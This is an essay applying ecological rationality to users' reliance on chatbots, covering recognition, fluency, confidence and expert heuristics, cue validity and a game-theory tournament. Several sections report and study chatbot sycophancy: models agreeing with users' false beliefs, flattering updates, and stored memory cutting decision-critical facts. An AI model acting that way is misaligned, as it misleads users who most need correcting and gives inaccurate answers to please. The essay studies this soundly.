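# Does ecological rationality predict when people wrongly rely on chatbots that adapt to them?

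## Ecological rationality and the ways a chatbot adapts to its user

Ecological rationality is a theory of when simple rules of judgment succeed and when they fail. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, many of them at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, have developed it since the 1990s. They hold that no rule is rational or irrational in itself, because how well it works depends on how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it. In the classic examples, the facts being judged don't change with the person judging them. A city's population, for instance, is the same whoever guesses it. A chatbot's answer is harder to judge because it can change with the wording of the question and the user's history. Whether the theory still predicts people's mistakes under those conditions is an open question.

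### Rules and their environments

Ecological rationality grew out of an objection that Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, raised in the 1950s. He objected that the standard account of rational choice requires a person to list every possible outcome, rank the outcomes and attach a probability to each, which nobody does and which is impossible for most decisions. His alternative, bounded rationality, describes people who have limited time, information and computing power and who settle for an option that is good enough. Simon also suggested that the environment often has properties that let people use a simple rule in place of a complicated one. Todd and Gigerenzer (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Situations*, adopt Simon's image of the mind and the task environment as the two blades of a pair of scissors, meaning that studying only one of them does not explain how people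 decide.

The programme also draws on the psychologist Egon Brunswik for the idea of a cue. A cue is an observable feature that people can use to infer something they cannot observe directly, such as the true size of a distant object or the wealth of a university. The environment structure is the statistical pattern that links what people can observe to what they want to know.

A heuristic is a simple rule of judgment that ignores part of the available information. *Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition in which the purpose of ignoring it is to decide more quickly, frugally or accurately than a complex method would. Much of the research in this field tries to explain how ignoring information can make decisions more accurate, which runs against common sense. Ecological rationality is the degree to which a heuristic fits the structure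 of its environment, and the term also refers to the study of that fit.

Accuracy is the natural standard for someone who takes a factual answer from a chatbot and acts on it. Many theories of rationality instead ask whether a person's beliefs and preferences are logically consistent. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, argues that this test has force only in "small worlds" such as lotteries, where one can know every possible state and every consequence. Elsewhere, the test should be whether judgments are true. Consistency is a poor stand-in for truth. In one study of 133 economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening had no positive correlation with the accuracy of those beliefs. Gigerenzer also cites a literature search that covered more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences and found no one who was continually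 exploited because of them. He concedes that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that there is none.

### City sizes and the recognition heuristic

In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans which city had more people, San Diego or San Antonio. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but roughly half had never heard of San Antonio and picked the name they knew. This is the recognition heuristic, in which someone who recognises only one of two objects infers that it ranks higher. Few of the Americans could have used it, since they generally knew both names.

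A dozen people are too few to prove much, but there is also evidence for why the rule should work. Newspapers mention large cities more often, and readers come to recognise the names. Across the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, population correlated at .70 with the number of *Chicago Tribune* articles mentioning the city. The number of articles correlated at .79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised the name. Recognition is therefore a clue to population, though only through press coverage. Essen and Dortmund are large but got little coverage, and few Chicago residents recognised their names.

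Knowing less can even improve accuracy. Suppose the recognised city is larger in 80% of the pairs where a person knows only one name, and a person who knows both names picks correctly 60% of the time. Someone who recognises all 100 cities on a test then scores 60%. Someone who recognises 50 of them scores nearly 68%, because about half the pairs contain one known and one unknown name, and choosing the known city is correct in 80% of those pairs.

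The rule fails when recognition has no connection to the question. Recognising a Swiss city's name is a good guide to its population, with a cue validity of .86 (the share of cases in which a cue that distinguishes between the options points to the right one). For judging which city is further from the centre of Switzerland, its validity is .51, about the same as a coin toss. People partly notice the difference, as their choices agreed with the rule in 89% of population judgments and 54% of distance judgments, according to *The recognition heuristic* (Goldstein, 2011).

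It also fails when familiarity comes from a source unrelated to the answer. Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed 16 residents of Munich the names of American cities in the laboratory once a week for four weeks. By the fourth week, the participants chose cities they had encountered only in the experiment over new ones 74% of the time, and their accuracy on repeated questions had fallen from 74.8% to 71.3%. Both the drop and the sample are small, but the mechanism is still worth considering because a person may not realise why a name has become familiar. The rule can also fail when the facts change. San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego in population within the city limits, so the Germans' rule would now give the wrong answer to the original question.

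Not everyone accepts that people use the rule at all. Oppenheimer (2003) pointed out that most people who recognise Berlin also know that it is one of Germany's largest cities, so their choices may reflect that knowledge rather than recognition alone. When Oppenheimer paired invented city names with real places famous for something other than size, such as Chernobyl, students judged the real place larger less than half the time. Goldstein replies that invented cities don't belong to any real class of objects, so recognition could have no measurable validity there. This dispute is about how people make their judgements, and it doesn't affect the finding that recognition correlates with population in some environments and not in others.

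### What decides whether a simple rule works

Hertwig and colleagues list the structural properties that researchers have found to matter. One is predictability, or how well the available cues predict the outcome. When prediction is hard, simple rules are more likely to match or beat elaborate ones. Another is redundancy. If the cues largely repeat one another, someone who stops after the first loses little. The spread of the cues' weights also matters. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, the first cue outweighs the rest combined, so someone who uses only that cue will make the same choice as someone who adds up all four. Finally, sample size matters because a person or a statistical model with only a few past cases to learn from cannot estimate many weights reliably.

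Conditions that suit simple rules are common. Gigerenzer reports an analysis by Özgür Şimşek of 51 real data sets, from medicine to engineering. In half of them, for at least 90% of the paired comparisons, checking cues in order and stopping at the first that distinguishes the options gives the same answer as weighing all the cues.

That explains why a simple rule can keep up. To see how it can win, it helps to split the error of a prediction into parts:

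prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much predictions scatter when the rule is fitted to different samples. Gigerenzer pictures two dartboards, one with darts in a tight cluster slightly off centre, the other with darts centred on the bull's eye but spread across the board. The tight cluster can have the smaller total error. A complicated model with many adjustable weights is like the scattered darts because it fits the accidents of its sample. A fixed rule has no weights to estimate, so it doesn't change with the sample. Experienced managers who treat customers as inactive after nine months without a purchase predict future buying better than a standard statistical model that uses more information. But ignoring information improves predictions only if it reduces the error from variance by more than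 it increases the error from bias. The size of the bias depends on the environment, because the information that remains must still be a roughly accurate guide to the truth there.

### Relying on an adviser

Taking advice can also be a heuristic. Todd and Gigerenzer describe patients who do what the doctor recommends, a rule they call the white-coat heuristic. It uses one cue, the recommendation, and ignores nearly all the medical evidence. This serves the patient well if the doctor understands the evidence and has no motive to recommend anything except the best treatment, but badly if the doctor fears a lawsuit, earns a fee for each procedure or cannot read health statistics. The patient may be unable to tell which is the case.

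People now ask chatbots many of the same questions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that users consult them about medical and legal matters, money, job searches and life in general, and that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Reliance means acting on a chatbot's answer or adopting it as one's own view. A user may err by accepting a wrong answer, which is over-reliance, or by rejecting a right one. Guarding against one error tends to increase the other. For example, a user who believes nothing a chatbot produces never over-relies but also rejects every correct answer. This section covers the information available to users when they decide whether to accept an answer, and the next covers the shortcuts they use to decide.

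### Three routes by which replies adapt

Batista and Griffiths (2026) give an example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A chatbot asked "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" is likely to agree that they are, and if asked whether they are getting shorter, it is likely to agree with that too. If it would say yes to both questions, its answer carries no information about movies, but a user who asked only one of them cannot notice this.

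Adaptation is any change in a chatbot's reply that comes from who the user is, how they word the question or what they said before. Sycophancy is narrower. It is a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user even when this makes its reply less accurate. Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in a personal quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user framed a request for advice. A model could do badly on one of these measures and well on another, so calling it "sycophantic" is not very informative unless the measure is named.

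Users have more control over how they word a question than over anything else a chatbot adapts to. For *Ask Don't Tell*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote yes/no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each as a statement, a belief or a conviction. The three models they tested showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, more in response to statements, still more to beliefs, and the most to convictions. The models were also more sycophantic when the wording was "I believe" than when it was "the user believes". The film question doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories, because it is grammatically a question but gives the model a belief to confirm.

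Conversation history and stored memory form a second route. Chatbots can take earlier messages into account, and some also keep details about a user between conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 38 people talked with a chatbot over two weeks. The researchers kept each person's conversations in a single running context, the text a model draws on when it writes a reply. According to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, they looked for excessive agreement, up to the point of giving incorrect information, and for mirroring of the user's values and political views. They found that interaction context often increases sycophancy, so a user who words a question neutrally may still get a reply slanted by earlier messages.

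Memory can also distort an answer when the model isn't agreeing with the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models given a note that the user prefers short answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical facts included fell from 88% to 70%. The models cut optional material more heavily than critical material, and most of the loss came from brevity itself. But the reader of a short answer cannot see what was left out, and a preference stored for convenience can shorten the answer to a question where the missing fact matters.

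The third route, approval training, happens before any conversation begins. Developers collect people's ratings of replies, or other signals of what people like, and adjust the model so that highly rated replies become more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training adapts the model to users in general, not to any one user. Raters who cannot check an answer may reward agreement as readily as accuracy, and Batista and Griffiths name this kind of training as part of the reason chatbots are so agreeable. OpenAI gave an example after an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. In the company's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

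The routes compound one another because approval training can make a model generally inclined to agree, while the wording and the history supply the particular view it agrees with. Users can rephrase a question, or clear a stored memory if they remember that it exists, but they cannot undo the training.

### Failure depends on what the user wanted

A chatbot is sometimes right to accept what its user says. In *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, Mike Caulfield describes building a tool that identifies film scenes from a user's description. Caulfield typed in a scene from *Romancing the Stone* that was playing on television at the time, and the tool replied that there was no evidence of such a scene and that Caulfield had probably misremembered it. A search tool has to accept some of what its user tells it, because one that disputes every premise is useless. On other occasions, though,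 Caulfield got names and details wrong and wanted the tool to correct them.

Other users want ideas to play with, or comfort, rather than facts. In the user discussions of ChatGPT analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% expressed positive feelings about its agreeableness, and one contributor who worked in mental health defended the affirming style on professional grounds. Another user became convinced that a project would succeed after treating the encouragement as a forecast, and later regretted trusting it.

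Gigerenzer insists that one must state the goal before judging whether a heuristic is ecologically rational. For a factual question, the goal is a true answer, so failure is fairly easy to define. It is much harder to define for a personal decision. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a measurably sycophantic chatbot still improved people's accuracy on tasks with correct answers, so agreeable advice can be informative. Tasks that depended on participants' own preferences had no correct answer, so Conlon and Schwardmann asked how confident people were that they had made the best decision for themselves. The chatbot raised that confidence, but a reply that merely flattered someone's first inclination could have the same effect.

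## Which shortcuts people apply to chatbot answers, and what the theory predicts

People usually can't check a chatbot's answer themselves, so they judge it by visible cues such as how well it reads, how sure it sounds and how knowledgeable its source appears. Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that such surface features create more trust than what users know about a system's accuracy. They contrast chatbots with factory automation, where operators receive formal training and learn a machine's limits by watching it perform. Their paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it suggests which cues people may use but not how much each one matters.

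### Trusting text that reads well

One rule is to believe a statement that is easy to read and understand. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews experiments in which participants were more likely to judge a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when it contrasted strongly with the screen's background, and found aphorisms more believable when they rhymed. Contrast and rhyme have nothing to do with truth, but the rule may still make sense outside the laboratory. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and readers should come across correct statements more often. For example, the Great Pyramid has one correct height and any number of wrong ones, so the correct figure should be repeated more.

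Reber and Unkelbach make the argument precise with Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

If true and false statements are equally fluent, the fluency terms cancel and only P(true) remains. Readers who believe fluent statements will then be right more often than not if most of the statements they encounter are true. But fluency doesn't help them, because they would do just as well by believing everything.

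Cue validity is a more demanding standard because it measures whether a cue separates right answers from wrong ones. *Heuristic decision making in medicine* gives the formula:

v = C / (C + W)

C is the number of correct inferences and W the number of wrong ones, counting only cases where the cue distinguishes between the options.

Suppose 80% of human writers' polished answers and 40% of their clumsy ones are right. Take 100 pairs, each with one polished and one clumsy answer, and assume the writers' errors are independent. Only the polished answer is right in about 48 pairs, and only the clumsy one is right in about 8. In the other 44, both are right or both are wrong, so the choice makes no difference. The validity of polish is therefore 48/56, or .86.

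Suppose all of a chatbot's answers are polished and 80% of them are right. There are no clumsy answers to compare them with, so C and W are both zero and the validity of polish can't be calculated. But someone who keeps believing polished answers will believe all of them and be right 80% of the time.

The mistakes do change, however. Suppose a reader accepts polished answers and rejects the rest. With 100 answers from human writers, half of them polished, the reader makes 30 mistakes, accepting 10 wrong answers and rejecting 20 right ones. With 100 answers from the chatbot, the same reader makes 20 mistakes, all by accepting wrong answers. Total mistakes fall by a third, but over-reliance doubles. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to act on a wrong answer than to ignore a right one.

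Conversely, a cue can be very informative without justifying belief. A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper imagined a world in which one statement in 1,000 is true, a third of true statements are fluent, and only one false statement in 1,000 is fluent. Fluency then raises the chance that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%, so a reader should still disbelieve most fluent statements.

Fluency may also depend on what the reader already believes. In the experiments reported in *Truth feels easy* (712 participants in total), people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. There was no such difference for statements whose truth they did not know. A reply that repeats a user's mistaken belief might therefore read more easily than one that corrects it, although these experiments did not involve chatbots.

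### Accepting by default

Many users probably apply an even simpler rule and accept the answer unless something looks wrong. This rule resembles the default heuristic, "If there is a default, do nothing about it", which people follow when they take the default as a recommendation from an institution they trust. *Heuristic decision making in medicine* illustrates the heuristic with organ donation. In 2003, about 12% of Germans, who had to opt in, were potential donors, compared with 99.9% of the French, who had to opt out. But following a default does not guarantee the intended outcome. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, cites a comparison of 35 countries that found no difference in actual donation rates between opt-in and opt-out systems.

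Accepting a chatbot's answers by default can be ecologically rational when the model is more accurate than the user. If the model is right 80% of the time and the user 60%, overriding the model on 20 randomly chosen questions lowers the expected number of correct answers among them from 16 to 12. Overriding helps only on questions where the user is more likely to be right than the model. An electrician who is right 90% of the time about wiring, where the model is right 70% of the time, would gain four correct answers on average by overriding it on 20 wiring questions. Users who don't know where the model is weak do best to accept every answer, even though this may look lazy.

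The argument holds only if the 80% figure applies to the questions this user asks, worded as this user words them. A model's score on a standard test comes from other questions, so it may not apply here. A user who accepts answers by default also gets no warning when one is wrong, which matters for a drug dose even if it may not for film trivia.

### Trusting confidence

The confidence heuristic is the rule that someone who sounds sure probably knows. Thomas and McFadyen proposed it as a mathematical model of how people share information, and Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, explain it with two friends choosing between two restaurants. One friend has heard good reports of a Thai place, and the other knows nothing about either restaurant. If the informed friend sounds surer, the other can sensibly defer without hearing the reasons. This works when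 both people want the same outcome and express confidence in proportion to what they know.

Pulford and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of students who had to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One student in each pair had a computer-generated portrait that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had a poor likeness. The students could talk but could not see each other's portraits. In a pilot study, people with good portraits were on average 71% confident when they chose the right face, while people with poor portraits were 38% confident when they chose a wrong one. Confidence was therefore a useful sign of who was right, and in the main experiments the better-informed student tended to persuade the other. In a later experiment with geometric shapes, the effect was similar in instant messages and face-to-face conversation, so people can apparently convey confidence through words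 alone.

The better-informed students also tended to suggest an answer first, which may have helped to persuade their partners. A chatbot nearly always answers first, whether or not it has good evidence. Its tone comes from training, and nothing ensures that it sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

The shared interest is also uncertain. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer, who knows more than the customer but whose confidence should not persuade anyone. Gulati and Oliver think chatbots resemble salespeople because the companies that deploy them set their objectives, and they point to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. The comparison is more plausible when a user asks which product to buy, but it seems too strong for many factual questions, since a company gains little from giving a user the wrong date for a battle.

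People can favour confidence even when it is unwarranted. In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the one whose estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose. However, according to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think more reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

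### Trusting an expert

Odette Wegwarth, a researcher on medical decisions, and Gigerenzer have studied the rule "trust your doctor", or the white-coat heuristic. Even economists, whose profession recommends careful calculation, use it. In a survey cited in *Heuristic decision making in medicine*, 66% of more than 100 American economists had followed their doctor's advice about prostate cancer screening without weighing the pros and cons.

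*Can facts trump unconditional trust?* (Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer, 2017) collects evidence that many doctors lack the statistical understanding and independence that the rule requires. In a survey of 412 American primary care physicians, 76% wrongly believed that better five-year survival among patients whose cancer was found by screening proves that screening saves lives. Finding a cancer earlier lengthens the time between diagnosis and death even if it doesn't delay death. In other surveys, 92% of 824 American physicians reported ordering tests for legal reasons, and 94% of 1,662 had some relationship with the pharmaceutical industry.

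Wegwarth and colleagues then tested how far people would follow poor advice. They interviewed 897 Germans and gave them information about an unnamed cancer screening test. Some read material modelled on real pamphlets, which described only the benefits, as a relative risk reduction. Others read about benefits and harms in absolute numbers. A benefit can look much larger in relative terms, since a fall in breast cancer deaths from 5 to 4 in every 1,000 women is also a reduction of 20%. Participants chose whether to have the test, then imagined their own doctor giving one-sided advice with no numbers. Among those whose choice conflicted with the advice, 33.1% of the pamphlet group switched to follow it, compared with 16.0% of the better-informed group. These choices were hypothetical, and a real doctor might have had more influence.

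A chatbot can look like an ideal expert because it answers on almost any subject and earns no fee for ordering a test, but its developer has commercial interests, and training on human approval can reward replies that please. "Trust your doctor" also assumes that the advice depends little on what the patient hopes to hear. Doctors sometimes give in to patients too, but a worried patient can get a second opinion from another doctor. Asking the same chatbot again in the same words does not provide an independent opinion. Users may also take a chatbot's agreement as a sign that their view is right, even though their own wording may have produced it.

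### The four predictions

Ecological rationality yields four predictions about reliance on chatbots. The cue prediction is that people misjudge answers when they use a cue with low validity. If polish, confidence or apparent expertise doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, people who use that cue should accept wrong answers about as readily as right ones. This prediction concerns how well people tell answers apart, and their overall accuracy can still be high with a useless cue if most answers are right, as the polish example showed.

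The feedback prediction is that people correct their trust in a chatbot only when they receive accuracy feedback, which is information from outside the chatbot that shows whether its answer was right. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which participants first saw statements they could easily recognise as true or false. In one condition, all the easy-to-read statements were false. These participants then treated ease of reading as a sign of falsehood when they judged new statements, so people can change how they interpret even a familiar cue when their experience contradicts it.

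*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports a similar pattern with human advice. Its 184 participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident. When participants learned the true weight after each guess, they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. In a second study, where this information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether they were accurate or not. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's record, which would have exposed a bad adviser, when the adviser was more confident. Chatbot users get quick feedback on some tasks, such as writing code, which either runs or crashes, but may never learn whether advice about a career or a marriage was right.

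The dependence prediction is that failures increase when replies depend on the user's view and that view is wrong. Suppose a chatbot repeats the user's view half the time and otherwise gives an answer that is right 80% of the time. Users who start with the right view receive correct replies 90% of the time, and users who start with the wrong view only 40% of the time. If 80% of users start out right, the chatbot's overall accuracy is still 80%, the same as if it ignored users' views. But the users who most need correcting receive correct replies only half as often as they would from a chatbot that ignored their views.

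The theory predicts that changing the rule people use, or the environment they use it in, restores accuracy. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists the statistics for breast cancer screening and asked how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. The answer was about 1 in 10, but 60% said 8 or 9 in 10. The researchers then presented the same facts as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 without cancer, so 9 of the 98 women with positive results have the disease. After seeing the counts, 87% of the doctors understood that the chance was about 1 in 10. For chatbots, a similar change might be to how users ask questions, what they check or how the system replies. The prediction would fail if such a change affected how much people trusted the answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong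 ones.

### Two rival explanations

Some of these failures may have a simpler cause, that people don't try hard enough. On this view, a user who accepts a wrong answer could have noticed the problem by thinking longer. The finding about reflective thinkers and the reluctance of Sah and colleagues' participants to pay for information both give this view some support. But effort helps only if the user can do something useful with it. A user can reread a polished, false answer and learn nothing new, whereas looking the fact up may settle it. The best test would reward people for accuracy while giving them no means of checking. If lack of effort is the main problem, they should still improve. Ecological rationality predicts little improvement unless the answers contain a valid cue that people had overlooked.

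The other rival explanation is that people reason well but start from a wrong assumption about how the evidence was selected. Reber and Unkelbach describe a study in which people judged how often homicide and stomach cancer caused death. Stomach cancer was about five times as common, but the news media covered homicide far more. Someone who took news reports as a fair sample of deaths could reason flawlessly and still get the answer wrong. A chatbot user might likewise mistake examples chosen to match the question for a fair sample of the evidence.

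Gigerenzer's research shows that people pay attention to how information was selected. In an earlier experiment, participants read a description of a man and judged whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. The researchers had made up the description but told participants that it was drawn at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Participants largely ignored these proportions. When Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated the experiment and let people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, most of this error disappeared.

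The selection account and ecological rationality both trace the mistake to the relation between a person and the available evidence, but they differ on how to correct it. If a wrong assumption is the whole problem, a truthful explanation of how a chatbot slants its replies should largely solve it. Ecological rationality predicts that an explanation alone will help less, because users who know that some replies are slanted still don't know which ones. Without a better cue, they can only discount every reply, and will then reject more right answers.

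### Which questions AI should answer well

Default acceptance depends on the model's accuracy, so it would help to know which questions a model is likely to get right. Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* illustrates the principle with Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu infections from online searches. The system had learned that flu peaks in winter, and it missed an outbreak that broke the usual pattern. The notes to Gigerenzer's interview on El Podcast list chess and translation as areas where AI works.

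The principle predicts that accepting a chatbot's answer is safer when the question has a settled, well-documented answer than when it concerns something like whether a particular business will survive. The blogger performativebafflement objects, in *human relevances last gasp*, that Gigerenzer set out the principle in a 2022 book that did not account for GPT-4 or later models. This objection is a good reason not to treat the principle as a list of things AI cannot do. The principle may still predict which questions remain harder than others, and researchers can test that by comparing a model's accuracy on stable and changing subjects. But the principle concerns only the stability of the facts, and a chatbot's answer about a stable fact can still change with the user.

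### The charge that "fit" is circular

Ecological rationality can predict whether a rule will work only if researchers judge how well the rule fits its environment before they see the result. If they judge the fit afterward, they can explain any result by saying that the rule fitted when it worked and did not fit when it failed. Gigerenzer has made a similar complaint about the rival tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, arguing that they never specified when people would use representativeness (judging by resemblance) or how it worked.

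In some cases, researchers can establish which rule wins without observing it first. The result about cue weights, for example, is a mathematical proof. Gigerenzer also insists on testing models with new data. In lecture slides, he asks for predictions about new populations, not just new cases from the same population.

To make the same kind of prediction about chatbots, researchers would need to measure cue validity before reliance. They could collect several hundred answers, have experts mark which were right, and have a separate group rate how confident each sounded. They could then calculate the validity of confidence on each subject, predict where users would fail to tell right answers from wrong ones, and test new users on new answers. If users could tell them apart just as well where validity was .5 as where it was .9, the prediction would be wrong.

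They would also need independent evidence of which shortcut people were using. Every rule described above leads the user to accept a fluent, confident answer from a seemingly expert source, so accepting one doesn't reveal which rule the user followed. Answers that are clumsily worded but confident, or fluent but hesitant, would show which cue people follow.

Cue validity is harder to measure when a chatbot adapts to its users. Confidence might be a good guide to accuracy in replies to neutral questions but a poor one in replies to users who have already stated a view. Researchers therefore cannot calculate a single cue validity for a chatbot and apply it to everyone. They would have to sample the replies that different users receive, including replies shaped by what those users wrote.

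## Whether simple rules can work when the environment responds to the person

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that simple rules had mostly been shown to work in environments that don't respond to the person using them. San Diego's population, for example, is the same whether or not a German student has heard of the city. He argued that simple rules would fail against intelligent rivals who can respond to them, writing, "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." A fielder can catch a ball by running so that the angle of gaze to it stays constant, which works because the ball doesn't change course in response. A liar can learn which signs listeners look for and avoid giving them. Sterelny's wider point is that competitors spoil the information available to one another by lying, hiding and passing for something they are not.

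The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes a similar distinction between benign and hostile environments in *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (Quillette, 2021), his review of a book by Steven Pinker. A benign environment has useful cues and nobody who exploits people's reliance on quick, intuitive judgments. A hostile one has few usable cues or misleading ones. An environment can also turn hostile when other agents work out which cues people use and arrange those cues to their own advantage, as advertisers do.

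Misleading cues are enough to make an environment hostile in Stanovich's sense, so a chatbot could qualify even if everyone who built it meant well. His remedy is slow, deliberate thinking that overrides the first response. Like any extra effort, this helps only users who have something better to base their judgment on. The review partly accounts for this limit by treating a lack of knowledge and a failure to think as separate sources of error.

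### A tournament of simple rules

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020), in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, answered Sterelny with a computer tournament. Ten strategies played one another in two-player games where both players choose at the same time, meet only once and know nothing of each other's past.

Standard game theory recommends a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone. To find one, a player has to work out the best reply to every choice on both sides. The Level-1 rule requires much less calculation. A Level-1 player treats all the opponent's choices as equally likely, adds up the payoffs the player could get from each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

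In one example from the paper, a player's payoffs are 58, 32 and 94 for Up; 34, 23 and 37 for Middle; and 70, 41 and 23 for Down. A Level-1 player chooses Up because its payoffs have the highest total (184, compared with 94 for Middle and 134 for Down), without looking at the opponent's payoffs. A Nash player expects the opponent to choose Left and so chooses Down, which would pay 70, while Up would pay 58. But if the opponent chooses Right, Up pays 94 and Down pays 23.

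The other strategies included random choice, a cautious rule that picks the action whose worst possible outcome is best, and a rule that aims for the highest combined payoff. Dominance-1 works like Level-1 but first rules out actions that no sensible opponent would take. Level-2 is the best reply to Level-1, and Level-3 is the best reply to Level-2.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig varied the number of actions from 2 to 20 and hid between 0% and 80% of the payoffs, in steps of five percentage points. They also varied whether the players' interests tended to coincide, conflict or do neither. This made 969 environments (19 × 17 × 3). In each environment, every strategy played itself and every other strategy in 25,000 randomly drawn games. The table gives average payoffs for five of the strategies. The last column shows how each strategy did against whichever opponent was worst for it, averaged across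 environments.

| Strategy | Interests coincide | Neither | Interests conflict | All environments | Worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 40.6 | 25.7 | 16.0 | 27.4 | 7.9 |
| Dominance-1 | 40.8 | 26.1 | 16.4 | 27.7 | 8.2 |
| Nash equilibrium | 43.1 | 18.7 | 1.9 | 21.2 | 2.2 |
| Highest combined payoff | 44.8 | 20.4 | 3.4 | 22.8 | 2.7 |
| Best worst outcome | 23.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 |

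Level-1 play beat Nash play overall. Its lead was largest when the players' interests conflicted, which is where Sterelny expected simple rules to do worst. Nash play is guaranteed to be the best reply only to an opponent who also plays Nash, and most opponents here did not do so. Nash play is also fragile when payoffs are missing, because one badly guessed payoff can change the equilibrium, whereas a Level-1 player averages over such errors.

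Part of the margin over Nash play comes from games that have no equilibrium in which both players settle on a definite action. In those games, the Nash strategy chose at random. Such games made up 93% of the largest games with conflicting interests. When Spiliopoulos and Hertwig counted only games that had such an equilibrium, Nash play was among the top strategies on average payoff, though never the sole leader, and it still trailed Level-1 against the worst opponents. So I would claim less than the raw scores suggest, only that a player who uses the simple rule gives up little and often gains.

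### How far the result carries over to chatbots

The tournament is good evidence against the broad claim that simple rules must fail against anyone who thinks strategically, but it doesn't test them against deception. Players sometimes couldn't see a payoff, but the ones they saw were always correct. Nobody could send messages, and the payoffs were drawn at random. A chatbot user, by contrast, gets both the answer and most of the cues for judging it from the same source.

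The strategies also didn't learn, whereas developers train a chatbot on many people's reactions before a new user types anything. The tournament strategy most like such a chatbot is Level-2, which is designed to exploit a Level-1 player. Being predictable hurts a player when the opponent's interests conflict with its own and helps when they coincide. Level-1 averaged −23.5 against Level-2 in the first case, its worst result against any opponent, and 74.1 in the second, its best.

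Spiliopoulos and Hertwig conjecture that if strategies could spread by success, Level-1 would remain important in many environments. Where players gain by outsmarting each other, however, Level-2 would tend to replace it, and Level-3 might follow. They did not run a tournament to test this.

Much therefore depends on how far a chatbot's replies serve the user's interests. Calling the environment "hostile" probably overstates the problem, because a company keeps customers by being useful, and on most factual questions the answer that pleases is the correct one. But interests that coincide on average can still conflict in a particular case. Even in the tournament's harmonious environments, some randomly drawn games set the players sharply against each other. Similarly, a chatbot trained on approval may serve its user well on nearly every question but badly on the few where the truth is unwelcome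 or hard to check.

### Why a cue is valid in the first place

Researchers have listed many environment structures that suit simple rules, but a list doesn't show when a structure will change. Hertwig and colleagues take up a proposal by Timothy Pleskac and colleagues (2021), who want theories of the mechanisms that produce these structures. Their example is the link between risk and reward. Large prizes tend to be rare, so people can estimate an unknown chance of winning from the price of a gamble and the size of the prize:

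estimated chance of winning = cost / (cost + prize)

If a ticket costs $1 and the prize is $99, the estimate is 1%. To explain why the pattern exists, Pleskac and colleagues borrow a model of how animals spread out over feeding grounds. Competitors move until nobody can do better elsewhere. The number of competitors in a place, n, is then proportional to the number of items there, m, multiplied by their size, s. Each competitor's chance of getting an item, p, is proportional to the number of items per competitor:

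n ∝ s × m and p ∝ m / n, so p ∝ 1 / s

The derivation also shows where the rule should fail. If a resource is unlimited, like air, nobody competes for it and the pattern doesn't arise. In a new market, the pattern may not have formed yet. It also weakens if competitors can't tell rich places from poor ones. Someone who knows only that big prizes are usually rare has no reason to expect these exceptions.

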